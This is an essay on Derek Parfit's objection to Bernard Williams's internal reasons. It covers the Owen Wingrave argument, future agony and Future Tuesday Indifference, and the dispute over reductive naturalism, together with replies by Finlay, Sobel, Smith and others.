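# Parfit's objection to Williams's internal reasons in "Reasons and Motivation"

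## Williams's view that all reasons depend on motivation

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Motivation* (1997) is a paper in moral philosophy about what it takes to have a reason to do something. Parfit wrote it for a symposium of the Aristotelian Society, a British philosophical society, and John Broome replied in the same volume under the same title. Parfit mainly argues against Bernard Williams, who held that all of a person's reasons to act depend on what already motivates that person. Parfit held that no reason depends on motivation in this way.

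A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, a desire or a belief, while a motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts. Parfit illustrates the difference by imagining that he jumps into a canal because of a false belief. He used the case again in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), where the belief was that his hotel was on fire. The belief gives him a motivating reason, but he only thinks he has a normative reason to jump. If the canal has frozen over, the ice is a normative reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate him if he does not know about it. Williams and Parfit disagree about normative reasons, and in their debate "reason" on its own means a normative reason.

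Williams and Parfit both accept that normative and motivating reasons often coincide. When someone sees that a fact counts in favour of an act, and acts because of it, that fact is both a normative and a motivating reason. They disagree about whether a person can have a reason that does not motivate them, and still would not after they had learned the facts and thought the matter through. Internalism about reasons is the view that a person has a reason to act only if the act is suitably connected to that person's motivations. Externalism is the view that a person can have a reason without such a connection.

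### From desires to the motivational set

Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979, reprinted 1981) starts from sentences of the form "A has a reason to φ", where φ stands for some act. Such a sentence is false on what Williams calls the internal interpretation if A has no motive that the act would serve, but it can still be true on the external interpretation. He begins with a deliberately crude model of the internal interpretation, on which A has a reason to φ if and only if φ-ing would serve some desire of A's. He calls this model "sub-Humean" because philosophers sometimes ascribe it to David Hume, whose own view was more complex.

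The model fails on a simple case. A man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. It would be very odd to say that he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. If he does drink it, his desire and belief explain his action in the same way as they would if the bottle contained gin. Williams refuses to conclude from this that the man has a reason, because a theory of reasons would then deal only with explaining what people do and not with their rationality. He instead amends the model so that a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong in thinking that the act would serve it. Both conditions apply to the drinker. His desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on his false belief that it is gin. His desire for gin does not depend on a false belief, but drinking from this bottle will not satisfy it.

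With that amendment, people can believe they have reasons they lack, and can have reasons they do not know of. The drinker believes he has a reason to drink but has none. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) points out, he also has an unknown reason not to drink, since he would want to leave the glass alone if he realised what was in it. Williams loosely limits such unknown reasons to cases where the unknown fact bears fairly closely and immediately on what the person does. In other cases, people would say only that the person *would* have a reason if he knew. A reason also need not be decisive, since someone can have a reason to do something and stronger reasons not to.

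Williams also broadens the account of what motivates people. He allows "desire" as a label for everything in a person's motivational set ("S") but thinks the word misleads. Besides ordinary desires, the set contains dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and projects that embody the person's commitments, and nothing in it has to be selfish.

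The set can also change through deliberation, which Williams takes to include much more than finding means to ends. He does not even count the bare discovery that an act would cause a desired result as practical reasoning. His examples of deliberation include looking for the most convenient or pleasant way to get something, ordering two aims in time so as to achieve both, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make for an entertaining evening. Any of these can show people that they have a reason they had not seen. Deliberation can also remove motivations. Someone who favours a certain development may lose the desire for it on properly imagining, for the first time, what it would be like. Imagination can create new desires too. Williams declines to say where this process stops, and he sees no sharp line between rational thought and "inspiration and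 conversion".

Williams combined these points in a later formula. *Practical Reason* (2006), a book chapter on this part of his work, gives the 2001 version, which he came to prefer: people have a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads from their own motivational set to their doing it. Such a route is a course of correct reasoning, free of false belief, from what motivates a person to an act. In an earlier statement of the formula, Williams specified that the route must start from the motivations the person actually has. Because of the words "only if", the formula officially gives only a necessary condition for having a reason, and leaves open whether every such route yields one.

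Williams corrects people's factual errors and bad reasoning but not their selfishness or imprudence. Stephen Finlay's *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009) quotes a 1989 paper in which Williams explains that anyone who deliberates at all already has an interest in getting the facts and the reasoning right. They need not have an interest in morality or in their own future. So the corrections for fact and logic come from the person's own motivational set, but a correction for selfishness might have to come from outside it.

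How far this restricts anyone's reasons depends on what people have in common. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a bank robber probably wants to belong to society, or to be loved or admired by others, and he could very probably reason soundly from either motivation to not robbing banks. But if he had no such motivation, then on Williams's view he would have no reason to stop. Immanuel Kant thought that correct deliberation would bring any rational agent to the demands of morality, whatever that agent's motivational set contained. Williams called this position a limiting case of internalism. Internalism about reasons therefore does not by itself entail that different agents have different reasons. It entails that if they all share a reason, each of them must be able to reach it by sound deliberation from their own motivational set.

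### Owen Wingrave and the argument against external reasons

Williams illustrates external reason claims with Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave. Owen's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen has no motivation to join and hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they would not withdraw this claim if they learned that no deliberation from his motivational set would lead him to enlist. They therefore mean the claim in the external sense.

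Williams argues that no claim of this kind is true. Set out in steps, with Owen as the example, the argument runs:

1. If something is a reason for a person to act, that person could act for it, and it would then figure in a correct explanation of the act.
2. An external reason claim cannot explain an act by itself. If the claim about Owen is true, it was true while he had no motivation to enlist, and only something that motivates him can explain his enlisting.
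3. Owen's *believing* the claim could explain it. But he does not believe it now, and in coming to believe it he would acquire a new motivation.
4. The externalist needs him to acquire it in the right way: he must gain the motivation because he comes to believe the claim, and come to believe it because he is deliberating correctly. Moving speeches from his relatives might give him both the belief and the motivation, but that is the wrong kind of cause.
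5. Owen has nothing to deliberate from. By hypothesis no motivation of his leads to enlisting by deliberation, and if one did, he would have had an internal reason all along.

Williams concludes that external reason claims are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted.

Premise 2 is hard to fault, and premise 3 is a concession Williams makes to his opponents, but the others are all open to doubt. John Tilley notes in *Motivation and Practical Reasons* (1997) that some philosophers take premise 1 for granted while others vigorously dispute it. People often act for the reasons they have, but it does not follow that every reason a person has could move that person. Some critics offer counterexamples in which the reason exists only because the person deliberates badly. For example, someone hopeless with money seems to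 have a reason to hire an adviser, but would lose that reason if they became able to think the matter through unaided. Finlay expects Williams to reply that such reasons are not genuinely internal, because the facts behind them are too far from anything the person could discover by deliberating.

Critics have objected more to premises 4 and 5, which both depend on what "correctly" means. If deliberating correctly means reasoning well from whatever motivations one has, premise 5 seems safe, but an externalist has no obvious grounds for accepting premise 4. There might be a reason for Owen that good reasoning from his present motivations would never reveal. John McDowell suggested that a person may need something more like a conversion to see such a reason. If deliberating correctly includes caring about the right things, an externalist can accept premise 4 and reject premise 5. Christine Korsgaard,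 who defends a Kantian view, made the related complaint that the argument assumes that reason gives people no guidance about which motives to have, which is part of what it was supposed to show. Finlay counts Parfit among the critics who accuse Williams of begging the question about rationality.

### The standard reading and Finlay's alternative

Most commentators have found a shorter argument in Williams's paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) calls the Classical Argument. According to this argument, a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it could motivate them. Belief alone cannot motivate anyone, since all motivation requires a desire. Therefore people have reasons only where they have suitable desires.

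The second premise, usually called the Humean theory of motivation, is itself controversial. Thomas Nagel, Stephen Darwall and others hold that some beliefs can move people without help from a desire. Jay Wallace adds that philosophers cannot settle causal questions in advance, so nobody is entitled to rule out that reflection alone produces a new motivation. Even if every motivation needs a desire, that desire need not have existed before the deliberation began.

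The phrase "could motivate" is also ambiguous. The first premise is plausible if it means that the consideration would motivate the person if they were fully rational, or perhaps virtuous. But a fully rational Owen might have desires that the actual Owen lacks, so the argument would not show that Owen's reasons depend on the desires he actually has. If "could motivate" instead means "could motivate this person with this psychology", that conclusion does follow, but the first premise is then more or less what Williams was trying to prove.

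Finlay thinks that Williams never offered this argument. He distinguishes four versions of it, finds each either question-begging or unpersuasive, and shows that they fit the text badly. Williams rejects the sub-Humean model outright. He also grants that the belief that one has a reason may motivate, which on the standard reading defeats his argument, yet he continues as if he had conceded nothing important.

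Finlay reads the argument as being about the concept of a reason. In 1963 Donald Davidson had argued that the reasons that justify an act also explain it, and that these reasons are the agent's desires and beliefs. The man with the petrol is a problem for Davidson, because his desire and belief explain why he drinks but don't give him a reason to drink. Finlay reconstructs Williams as keeping the link with explanation but changing what the reason explains. To say that a fact is a reason for someone to act is to say that it explains why they *would* be motivated to act if they deliberated soundly. An external reason would then have to explain a person's motivation independently of anything in their motivational set, and nothing could do that.

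Finlay's reading changes what an externalist has to answer. Suppose Owen comes to believe that his family's military tradition is a reason to enlist, and this belief moves him to enlist. This looks like a counterexample on the standard reading, because the motivation comes from belief alone, but it is irrelevant on Finlay's. Owen's belief explains why he enlists, even if it is false, but the tradition explains it only if he is disposed to respond to the tradition itself.

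Finlay's account makes much better sense of what Williams concedes in premise 3. It fits less easily with Williams's statement of what an external reason claim must entail, because Williams mentions only what the person would come to be motivated to do, not what would explain it. Finlay admits that this wording is awkward for his account. He also doesn't endorse the argument he has reconstructed. He thinks its weakest point is the opening claim about the concept of a reason. Even if a reason is some kind of explanation, it may explain why the act would be good in some respect, rather than why anyone would do it.

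### Judgement internalism

Philosophers also use the word "internalism" for a different view, judgement internalism, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is to some degree motivated to do it. This view applies whether or not the judgement is true, and it matters mostly in disputes over whether moral judgements are beliefs. Internalism about reasons, which Darwall distinguished by calling it "existence" internalism, is about which reasons people have, including reasons they haven't noticed.

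A philosopher can accept either view and reject the other. An externalist about reasons might say that Owen has a reason to enlist although none of his motivations would lead him to, but that he would feel some pull towards enlisting if he sincerely judged that he ought to. Williams grants something close to this second claim in premise 3, so long as it leaves room for weakness of will. Conversely, an internalist about reasons can allow that someone who has a reason to act, and correctly judges that they ought to act on it, may be too depressed to feel any inclination to do so.

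## Parfit's case for reasons that do not depend on desire

Williams's argument depends on what counts as deliberating correctly, and Parfit answers it by separating two kinds of rationality. People are procedurally rational, whatever their aims, if they deliberate in the right way, which means getting the facts, fully imagining the effects of their possible acts, judging probabilities correctly and avoiding wishful thinking. To be substantively rational, they must also care about what they have reason to care about. Parfit draws this distinction in *On What Matters* (2011), in passages that the philosopher Michael Smith quotes to criticise in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*.

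Williams's sound deliberative route requires only procedural rationality, so an externalist can agree that a reason would motivate anyone who was substantively rational but deny that it must motivate everyone who deliberates well. External reasons can still motivate people, because believing that one has such a reason may itself produce the desire to act on it.

Finlay (2006), in *The Reasons that Matter*, cites Parfit's 1997 paper for this last claim. Parfit, in *Normativity* (2006), endorses a view he finds in Thomas Nagel's early work. According to Nagel, believing that one has a reason does not guarantee motivation, but it is enough to explain a desire or an act if nothing interferes. Someone in a burning building may conclude that they should jump but irrationally fail to jump. A fully rational person would go from "I should" to jumping without further thought.

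The causal claim removes an obstacle to external reasons but does not show that there are any. Finlay imagines a woman, Annie, whose thoughts of horses always cause her to want to jump off a cliff. Nobody would conclude that horses give her a reason to jump. To show that external reasons exist, Parfit needs cases in which a person plainly has a reason that deliberation would not lead them to act on.

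### The medicine case

Williams himself gives an example in *Internal and External Reasons*, where he considers a person who needs a medicine to stay healthy but has no interest in taking it. The person is not mistaken about any fact, and no deliberation from their existing motivations would make them want the medicine. Williams accepts that this person has no reason, in the internal sense, to take it. He adds that these are strong assumptions and that people are seldom able to know that they hold. When others insist that the person has a reason, they may be thinking that at some level the person must want to be well.

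Parfit returned to the case in 2006 and rejected Williams's verdict. He thinks the patient has reasons to care about their own future, and that failing to care does not remove these reasons, because they are reasons *for caring*. Reasons for belief work the same way. Fingerprints on a gun are still evidence against a suspect even if a detective refuses to be swayed by them.

Williams reasonably cautions that such cases are rare, but this does not answer the objection. Their rarity explains why people who meet an indifferent patient would usually be right to say that the patient has a reason, but not why a patient who would remain indifferent even after sound deliberation has none. Williams has to accept that such a patient has no reason, and how much this counts against him depends on how confident one is that the patient does have one.

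The case is about prudence, not morality, which makes Parfit's position easier to defend. Parfit points out that someone can be an externalist about prudential reasons and still agree with Williams that a person who acts wrongly may have no reason to act differently. Many critics of Williams go further and object that moral obligations give people reasons whatever they want. Finlay describes both this objection and its converse, that Williams's view also implies that people have reasons where they seem to have none. For example, if Jill has a strong urge to ram the car that cut her off, most people would not say that this gives her a reason to do it, and Jill might agree.

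Williams also asked what leverage external reasons would give anyone over a fanatical Nazi. Parfit thinks this is the wrong test. People who say that the Nazi has a reason to stop are trying to say something true, and it may be true even if it has no effect on him. Parfit distinguishes the *normative force* of a reason, which concerns what people should do, from its *motivating force*, which concerns what moves them. He thinks Williams and many others, including Nagel in his first book, confused the two.

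### Reasons that come from what people want

In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) Parfit offers a value-based account of reasons and contrasts it with desire-based theories. He says the contrast roughly matches the one between external and internal reasons. On desire-based theories, all practical reasons come from people's desires or aims. A person has a reason to act if the act might help to fulfil a present desire, or if they would be motivated to do it after informed deliberation. On value-based theories, reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. Parfit is inclined to think that "good" is only shorthand here. A drug is good if it is safe and effective, and its safety and effectiveness are the reasons to prefer it, with its goodness adding no further reason.

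An object-given reason comes from features of the thing wanted or done, while a state-given reason comes from the effects or value of having the desire. If someone knew they would be tortured tomorrow, it might be better for them to want the torture, since they could then look forward to it. On Parfit's view, this makes it rational to try to acquire the desire, but the desire itself would still be irrational, because nothing about torture makes it worth wanting.

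The two families differ over which reasons they can recognise. Parfit's example is the desire that another person's suffering should end:

| Reason to want the suffering to end | Value-based theories | Desire-based theories |
|---|---|---|
| Object-given, for its own sake | Its ending would be good in itself | None |
| Object-given, for its effects | The sufferer could enjoy life again | We want the sufferer to enjoy life again |
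| State-given, for its own sake | Having this sympathetic desire is good in itself | We want to have sympathetic desires |
| State-given, for its effects | Our sympathy would comfort the sufferer | We want the sufferer to be comforted |

Desire-based theories leave the first row empty because any reason to want the suffering to end for its own sake would have to come from already wanting this, and having a desire is not a reason to have it. Someone may have a reason to exercise because it keeps them healthy, and a reason to want health because illness is painful. On Parfit's view, a value-based theorist can end this chain with the reason everyone has to want to avoid pain. He concludes that desire-based theories "are built on sand" because they have to end it with a desire that nobody has any reason to have.

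On the value-based view, the facts that make an aim worth achieving give a person reasons both to want it and to pursue it, and the person would have these reasons even without the desire. Desire-based and value-based theories often support the same acts, because what people want is usually worth achieving in some way. Parfit uses this overlap to explain how so many philosophers could think that desires provide reasons. The theories differ about what determines a reason's strength, which is the strength of the desire on most desire-based theories and how worthwhile the aim is on value-based ones.

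Parfit accepts that some reasons depend on desires. People who want to win a game will enjoy winning it, and people who can't get what they want may be distressed or distracted. They would not have these reasons without the desires. But on Parfit's account, the enjoyment or distress counts in favour of acting, not the fact that they have the desire. He can therefore claim, as he does in the abstract of the 1997 paper, that all reasons are external. The claim is about what provides a reason, so a desire may still be a condition for having one. The claim also does not imply that everyone has the same reasons. Facts about the object can include its relation to the person, so a parent may have reasons to care about a particular child that a stranger lacks.

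### Future agony

The medicine case leaves some room for doubt, since people disagree about how much anyone must care about their health. Parfit therefore came to rely on agony. In 2001 he described someone who chooses agony tomorrow in order to avoid mild pain now. By *On What Matters* he was calling the argument from such cases decisive, according to David Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, who worked from a 2009 draft. "Subjectivism" is Parfit's later name for desire-based theories. Set out in full, the argument is:

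1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony.
2. On desire-based theories, people have this reason only if avoiding the agony would serve a desire they have now, or would have now after informed and procedurally rational deliberation.
3. Someone could deliberate in that way and still have no such desire.
4. On desire-based theories, that person has no reason to want to avoid future agony.
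5. Desire-based theories are therefore false.

The agony in Parfit's example has to lie in the future because desire-based theories can easily account for a reason to end present agony. A state is agony only if the person having it intensely dislikes it, so a person in agony now strongly wants it to stop. But people can know that they will hate something later and not care about it now. A smoker who is indifferent to the distant future knows that lung cancer would frustrate many of her later desires. Parfit argues that anyone who cites those later desires as a reason for her to stop smoking now has already abandoned desire-based theories, which appeal only to present desires.

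Sobel and Smith both accept that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. They reply that procedural rationality requires more than Parfit allows, so that nobody who deliberated perfectly could be indifferent to future agony.

Sobel proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle, on which a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. A person who will have a desire-based reason to escape agony next week would then have a reason to prevent it today. Sobel thinks desire-based theorists can build this principle into their account of ideal deliberation, because it does not tell anyone what is worth wanting. Parfit suggested to him in conversation that a procedural rule may govern only what goes into deliberation, not what comes out. Sobel answers with the rule that preferences should be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also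 prefers A to C. Philosophers have always treated this rule as procedural, even though it restricts the outcome of deliberation.

One worry, which goes back to Nagel, is that if reasons transfer from a person's future to their present, they might as well transfer from one person to another. Sobel replies that because people exist over time, an agent's future concerns are still that agent's own, unlike a stranger's. He grants that he has mostly argued that the principle is compatible with desire-based theories, not that it is true. If Parfit refuses to call the resulting view desire-based, Sobel is happy to give up the label, since all reasons would still ultimately come from attitudes that people have no reason to have.

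Sobel's reply may well succeed for desire-based theories in general, but it helps Williams less. To adopt the transfer principle, Williams would have to give up his view that deliberating does not by itself commit anyone to caring about their own future. Sobel suspects that Williams was Parfit's real target. Parfit never explains why a desire-based theory may appeal only to present desires. The restriction makes sense if, as Williams thought, reasons must be able to explain what a person does at the time, since a future desire cannot explain a present act.

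Sobel also objects to Parfit's account of pain. On this account, pain is bad because the person dislikes the sensation, and nobody has any reason to like or dislike a sensation. So the reason to avoid agony comes from an attitude that the person has no reason to have. Parfit answers that likings are not desires, because people can like or dislike only what they are feeling now, and a liking cannot be fulfilled as a desire can. Sobel thinks this shows at most that likings differ from desires *about* pleasure and pain, and they might still be desires of another sort. Either way, Parfit can no longer say that an attitude helps to generate a reason only if the person has a reason to have that attitude. That weakens the charge that desire-based theories are built on sand, though the indifferent person remains a problem for Williams.

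Smith tries instead to derive a desire to avoid agony from the idea of a coherent mind. On his account, a rational agent has the capacities to form beliefs for reasons and to realise desires. These can conflict, as in wishful thinking, where a person's desires distort their beliefs. Smith argues that the capacities fit together fully only in someone who wants, for its own sake, to protect them in themselves and others, now and in the future. Agony destroys a person's ability to use these capacities, so every fully coherent person would want to avoid it as a means of protecting them.

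Parfit had anticipated this kind of argument. In *On What Matters* he considers the claim that anyone "fully rational" would want to avoid future agony, and replies that it is true only of substantive rationality. Procedural rationality, he says, requires no particular aims, "except perhaps for the few desires without which we could not even be agents". Smith objects that desire-based theorists need not assume a requirement to avoid agony at the start, and that nothing stops them from deriving one.

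Smith is right about the logic, and Parfit almost concedes the point in his parenthetical exception. Smith's derivation is less convincing. It implies that agony is bad because it interferes with thought and action, whereas most people would say that agony is bad because of how it feels. The derivation also depends on Smith's suggestion that agony differs from ordinary pain in disabling these capacities, so it gives no obvious reason to prefer a mild pain to a worse one that leaves them intact. Williams could not easily accept the derivation either, because it implies that coherent agents must care about other people's capacities, whatever is in their own motivational sets.

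### Future Tuesday Indifference

In Parfit's best-known example, a man cares about his future suffering in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He knows that the pain will be just as bad and just as much his own, and that Tuesday is only a division of the calendar, so he has no excuse for his indifference. In 2001 Parfit compared him with people who put off an ordeal until tomorrow although the delay will make it much worse. Their preference is also contrary to reason, but less clearly, because a pain's distance in time might be some reason to care a little less about it, while its falling on a Tuesday is no reason at all.

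Philosophers who avoid judging what people want use other tests for irrational desires. They ask whether a desire has bad effects, arose in a suspect way, would survive informed deliberation, and is consistent with the person's other desires. Parfit argues that a desire could pass such tests and still be irrational, because none of them assesses what the desire is for.

Smith had argued in 2009 that the man fails the test of consistency, because he draws an arbitrary distinction between Tuesdays and other days, which makes his desires less unified. Parfit replies, in a passage Sobel quotes from the draft, that a preference is arbitrary only if no fact about its object gives a reason for it. Preferring the less painful of two ordeals also treats them differently, but nobody calls that arbitrary, because the difference in pain is a reason. Calling the man's preference arbitrary therefore relies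 on object-given reasons. Sobel thinks this begs the question. If the man will later want the pain to stop, that fact about the pain might give him a reason to avoid it now. This reason would come from a desire but still count as object-given on Parfit's own definition.

Sharon Street took a bolder position in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She accepts that if the man's values really are coherent and imply this preference, he has no reason to avoid agony on a future Tuesday. She argues that this conclusion sounds absurd because readers fill in the brief example with ordinary human psychology, picturing someone who deep down does care about Tuesday's pain and is confused or in denial. In her view, a person who fully lacked that concern and had thought through the implications would be so alien that ordinary intuitions about him deserve little trust.

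Street's reply is the most consistent one open to Williams, who said something similar about how rarely anyone could be sure of the medicine case. It explains why the example is hard to judge. But Parfit has already stipulated the facts that seem to matter most, that the pain will be just as painful and that the man himself will feel it. Someone who thinks those facts give the man a reason will not change their mind on learning more about how thoroughly he disregards them.

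### Whether desires ever give reasons

Even if the agony argument succeeds, it shows only that *some* reasons do not come from desires. In *On What Matters*, Parfit gives a further argument that *none* do, which Jeff Behrends (2016) calls the All or None Argument in *Normative Source and Extensional Adequacy*. Parfit argues that if desires give reasons, what a desire is for makes no difference, so either all the desires for ends that survive ideal deliberation give reasons or none do. If all did, a person who wanted to be in agony for its own sake could have a decisive reason to bring it about. Nobody could have such a reason, so Parfit concludes that no desires give reasons.

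Behrends amends this argument. A prisoner who can do nothing to get to Seattle has no reason to act on a desire to go there, so Parfit should say that all such desires *could* give reasons. Behrends thinks the amended argument works against the view that all reasons come from desires, and that internalists' attempts to escape it fail. They might exclude desires that conflict with a person's own values, as Donald Hubin has proposed, but the person in Parfit's example has no values that conflict with being in agony. If they excluded the desire simply because it is a desire for agony, they would abandon the idea that attracts people to internalism.

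But the argument does not establish that no reasons come from desires. On a hybrid view, some do and others do not. A desire for agony might then give a person a reason that is never decisive, because the nature of agony gives a much stronger reason against it. Behrends cites Mark Schroeder's example, in which Ronnie loves dancing, Bradley hates it, and both are invited to a party with dancing. Ronnie seems to have a reason to go that Bradley lacks, and the obvious explanation is that they want different things.

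Parfit can say that Ronnie's reason is that he will enjoy the dancing. This is harder to say about desires whose fulfilment brings no enjoyment. Some people want posthumous fame for its own sake, though they will not be there to enjoy it. If such fame is not worth having, then on Parfit's view they have no reason to pursue it beyond whatever pleasure or distress the desire causes while they are alive. On a hybrid view, wanting it could itself give them some reason to pursue it.

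## What it means to say that someone has a reason, and Broome's reply

Parfit's examples can persuade only people who understand what it would be to have a reason that no motivation supports. Williams doubted that anyone understands this. Finlay quotes his complaint that externalists do not "offer any content for external reasons statements", and that they leave it unclear when such statements are appropriate. Internalists can at least explain reasons in terms of sound deliberation. Externalists usually say only that a reason counts in favour of an act. T. M. Scanlon explains reasons this way, and adds that nobody can analyse "counting in favour" any further.

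Parfit replied in 1997 that nobody should expect an analysis of what it means to have a reason. He wrote that normative concepts "form a fundamental category", as temporal and logical concepts do. People cannot explain time without temporal words such as "before" and "later", but they understand these words well. According to the position he called non-reductive normative realism, there are truths about reasons, and nobody can restate them in non-normative terms. Parfit didn't expect these truths to be like ordinary empirical truths, or people's knowledge of them to be like their knowledge of the world around them.

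This answers only part of Williams's complaint. A word can have a clear meaning without a definition, but Williams also wanted to know how anyone can tell when an external reason claim is true. The comparison with time doesn't help much, because people can check most claims about time by observation. Logic is a better comparison, since people learn logical truths by thinking about them, but they agree about elementary logic far more than they agree about reasons.

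### Parfit's argument against reductive naturalism

Parfit also argued that the internalist's apparently clearer account cannot be right if it is meant to say what reasons are. His target was reductive naturalism, the view that facts about reasons are the same as natural facts, such as facts about what would motivate someone. He considered two versions of this view.

According to the first version, "Owen has a reason to enlist" *means* that Owen would be motivated to enlist after informed deliberation. Parfit objects in *On What Matters* that such definitions make theories of reasons trivial (Kirchin 2017, *Reading Parfit*). Desire-based theorists want to make the substantive claim that people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their fully informed desires. But if "have most reason to do" just means "would best fulfil their fully informed desires by doing", they are claiming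 only that the act that would best fulfil these desires is the act that would best fulfil them. Nobody could disagree with that or learn from it what to do.

The objection is not conclusive, because a correct definition can surprise people who have used a word for years. It also has limited force against Williams, because his preferred formula states only a necessary condition for having a reason. Most of the reductive views that Parfit found plausible and interesting did not depend on definitions anyway.

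On the second version, "has a reason" and "would be motivated after informed deliberation" differ in meaning but pick out the same fact, just as "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but pick out the same substance. Someone who knows no chemistry can understand both terms and still wonder whether a glass of H2O is a glass of water. Howard and Laskowski (2021), in *The World is Not Enough*, trace the use of this model in ethics to Saul Kripke's theory of reference. On that theory, speakers first apply the word "water" to a sample, and from then on the word refers to whatever substance the sample consists of, even if nobody knows what that is.

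The model seems to give naturalists an answer to an older argument by G. E. Moore. Moore pointed out that people can always sensibly ask whether something with a given natural property is good, whereas nobody who understands the words asks whether a bachelor is unmarried. He inferred that goodness is not a natural property. But people could once sensibly ask whether H2O was water, so such a question shows only that there are two concepts, not that there are two properties. Similarly, Owen's family may know exactly what would motivate him and still wonder whether he has a reason to enlist. A naturalist can say that they are thinking about one fact in two ways.

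Parfit first objected to this version in 1997, and in 2011 he restated the argument as the Normativity Objection. He argued that a concept can leave open what something is while still ruling out many answers. Before modern physics, heat might have turned out to be the energy of moving molecules or a substance, but it could not have turned out to be a shade of blue. Similarly, someone who claimed that rivers were sonnets could not defend the claim by saying it wasn't meant as a truth about the meanings of words. Parfit believed that the concept of a reason rules out every natural fact in the same way, "though much less obviously".

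David Copp, who defends naturalism, replied in *Normativity and reasons* (2012). Howard and Laskowski report that he accepts the comparison with heat and agrees that rightness could not be a rocket or a yellow rose. But he proposes that right acts are those that conform to standards that enable societies to meet their needs. This may be false, but it is not absurd as the rocket proposal is. Parfit needs to show that people who understand the concept of rightness can rule out *every* natural property, and his examples only show that they can rule out some.

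In a chapter of Kirchin's collection, Copp returns to the dispute and discusses Parfit's charge that naturalism is close to nihilism. Parfit argues that if naturalists are right, people could state every fact in natural terms and would not need normative ones. Copp replies that a property can be both natural and normative. People would also lose something if they gave up normative concepts, because someone can believe that torture reduces the general welfare without believing that it is wrong. Even if wrongness were the same property as reducing the general welfare, anyone without the concept of wrongness could not have the second belief. Copp adds that non-naturalists are in an awkward position, since they hold that no natural property could be normative but usually decline to say what being normative consists in.

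In *What Normativity Cannot Be* (2020), Matthew Bedke thinks that Parfit's objection succeeds only if normative concepts reveal the nature of the properties they pick out. The ordinary concept of water does not reveal the nature of water, which chemists had to discover. If the concept of a reason does reveal the nature of reasons, then anyone who has the concept can see that being a reason is not a psychological property. Bedke calls the premise about normative concepts highly controversial, and a naturalist who thinks they work like the concept of water will deny it.

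### Howard and Laskowski's defence of Parfit

Howard and Laskowski defend Parfit by asking how anyone knows that rightness is not a yellow rose. Naturalists who follow the water model closely think the whole meaning of "rightness" is the thing it refers to, as with a proper name. But understanding the name "Bill" isn't enough to know that Bill is not a yellow rose, because someone might have given that name to a rose. So these naturalists have to say that people must investigate to know that rightness isn't a yellow rose, which Howard and Laskowski find incredible.

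A more sophisticated naturalist can add a description that settles what the word refers to. "Water" might refer to whatever actually fits the description "the stuff in our taps, lakes and streams". Similarly, "rightness" might refer to whatever actually fits the description "the type of act that a maximally informed observer would want to perform". Howard and Laskowski offer this description only as an illustration. It would explain how people know that rightness is not a yellow rose, since a rose is not a type of act.

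But the sophisticated naturalist must also account for everything else that people know simply by understanding moral words. Nobody who understands what a prime number is thinks that seven is prime partly because today is Monday. Howard and Laskowski argue that it is just as clear that no true moral principle holds partly because today is Monday, or because of where anyone is.

Howard and Laskowski explain this with Kit Fine's distinction between truths that hold because of how things are and truths that hold regardless of how things are. It is a necessary truth that Socrates either exists or does not, but it belongs to the first kind, since in every possible situation either his existence or his nonexistence makes it true. That Socrates is identical to himself is a truth of the second kind. They place mathematical truths and basic moral principles in this second group. The facts that scientists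 study concern what is where and when, so Howard and Laskowski conclude that no such facts could make a moral principle true.

Howard and Laskowski grant that this counts only against naturalists who reduce moral principles to facts located in space and time. A naturalist could reject Fine's distinction, or include other kinds of facts in the reduction, though the resulting view might be hard to distinguish from Parfit's.

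A naturalist can also answer more directly. If being right just is maximising pleasure, the principle that right acts are those that maximise pleasure states an identity. Fine's own example of a truth that holds regardless of how things are is also an identity, that of Socrates with himself. The fact that water is H2O doesn't depend on its being Monday either, but water is still a natural substance. So naturalism seems compatible with moral principles that don't depend on times and places. Howard and Laskowski do show that naturalists need a better account of moral words than the simple comparison with water, but Parfit made the much stronger claim that naturalism could not possibly be true.

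### Two replies on behalf of internalism

Finlay replies to Parfit in *The Reasons that Matter* by accepting external reasons but denying that they have the importance Parfit gives them. He starts from the ordinary use of "reason" for any fact that answers a "why?" question. A normative reason explains why something would be good, where "good" may mean good only relative to some end or standard. Chess, etiquette and morality therefore give people reasons regardless of what they want. But such a reason need not *matter* to a particular person. Someone who rightly wants to offend the other guests at a dinner can ignore the reasons of etiquette completely. Finlay thinks reasons matter to people, in the sense that interests him, only if they connect with something those people already care about.

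This lets Finlay agree with Parfit that the indifferent patient has a reason to take the medicine, while keeping much of what attracted Williams to internalism. Finlay thinks Parfit cannot explain why anyone should be guided by a fact that has an unexplainable property and is unconnected to their concerns. Externalists sometimes answer that asking why one should do something is the same as asking for a reason to do it, so nobody can sensibly ask why they should act on their reasons. Finlay thinks the question is sensible, and takes this as evidence that Parfit's account is wrong.

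Parfit would not accept that mattering depends on what people care about. In *Normativity*, he discusses the philosopher Richard Hare's story about a young Swiss guest who read a book by Camus and decided that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it. The guest was concerned about several things, so he cheered up. Parfit comments that Hare does not understand another use of "matters", in which suffering matters even if nobody is concerned about it.

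Finlay's distinction between having a reason and having one that matters moves the disagreement from "reason" to "matters". If the two sides use these words in different senses, as Parfit came to suspect, they may not be disagreeing. Finlay takes up this suspicion in *Defining Normativity* (2019). He allows that "normative" may have several meanings but is optimistic that philosophers who use it still share a subject.

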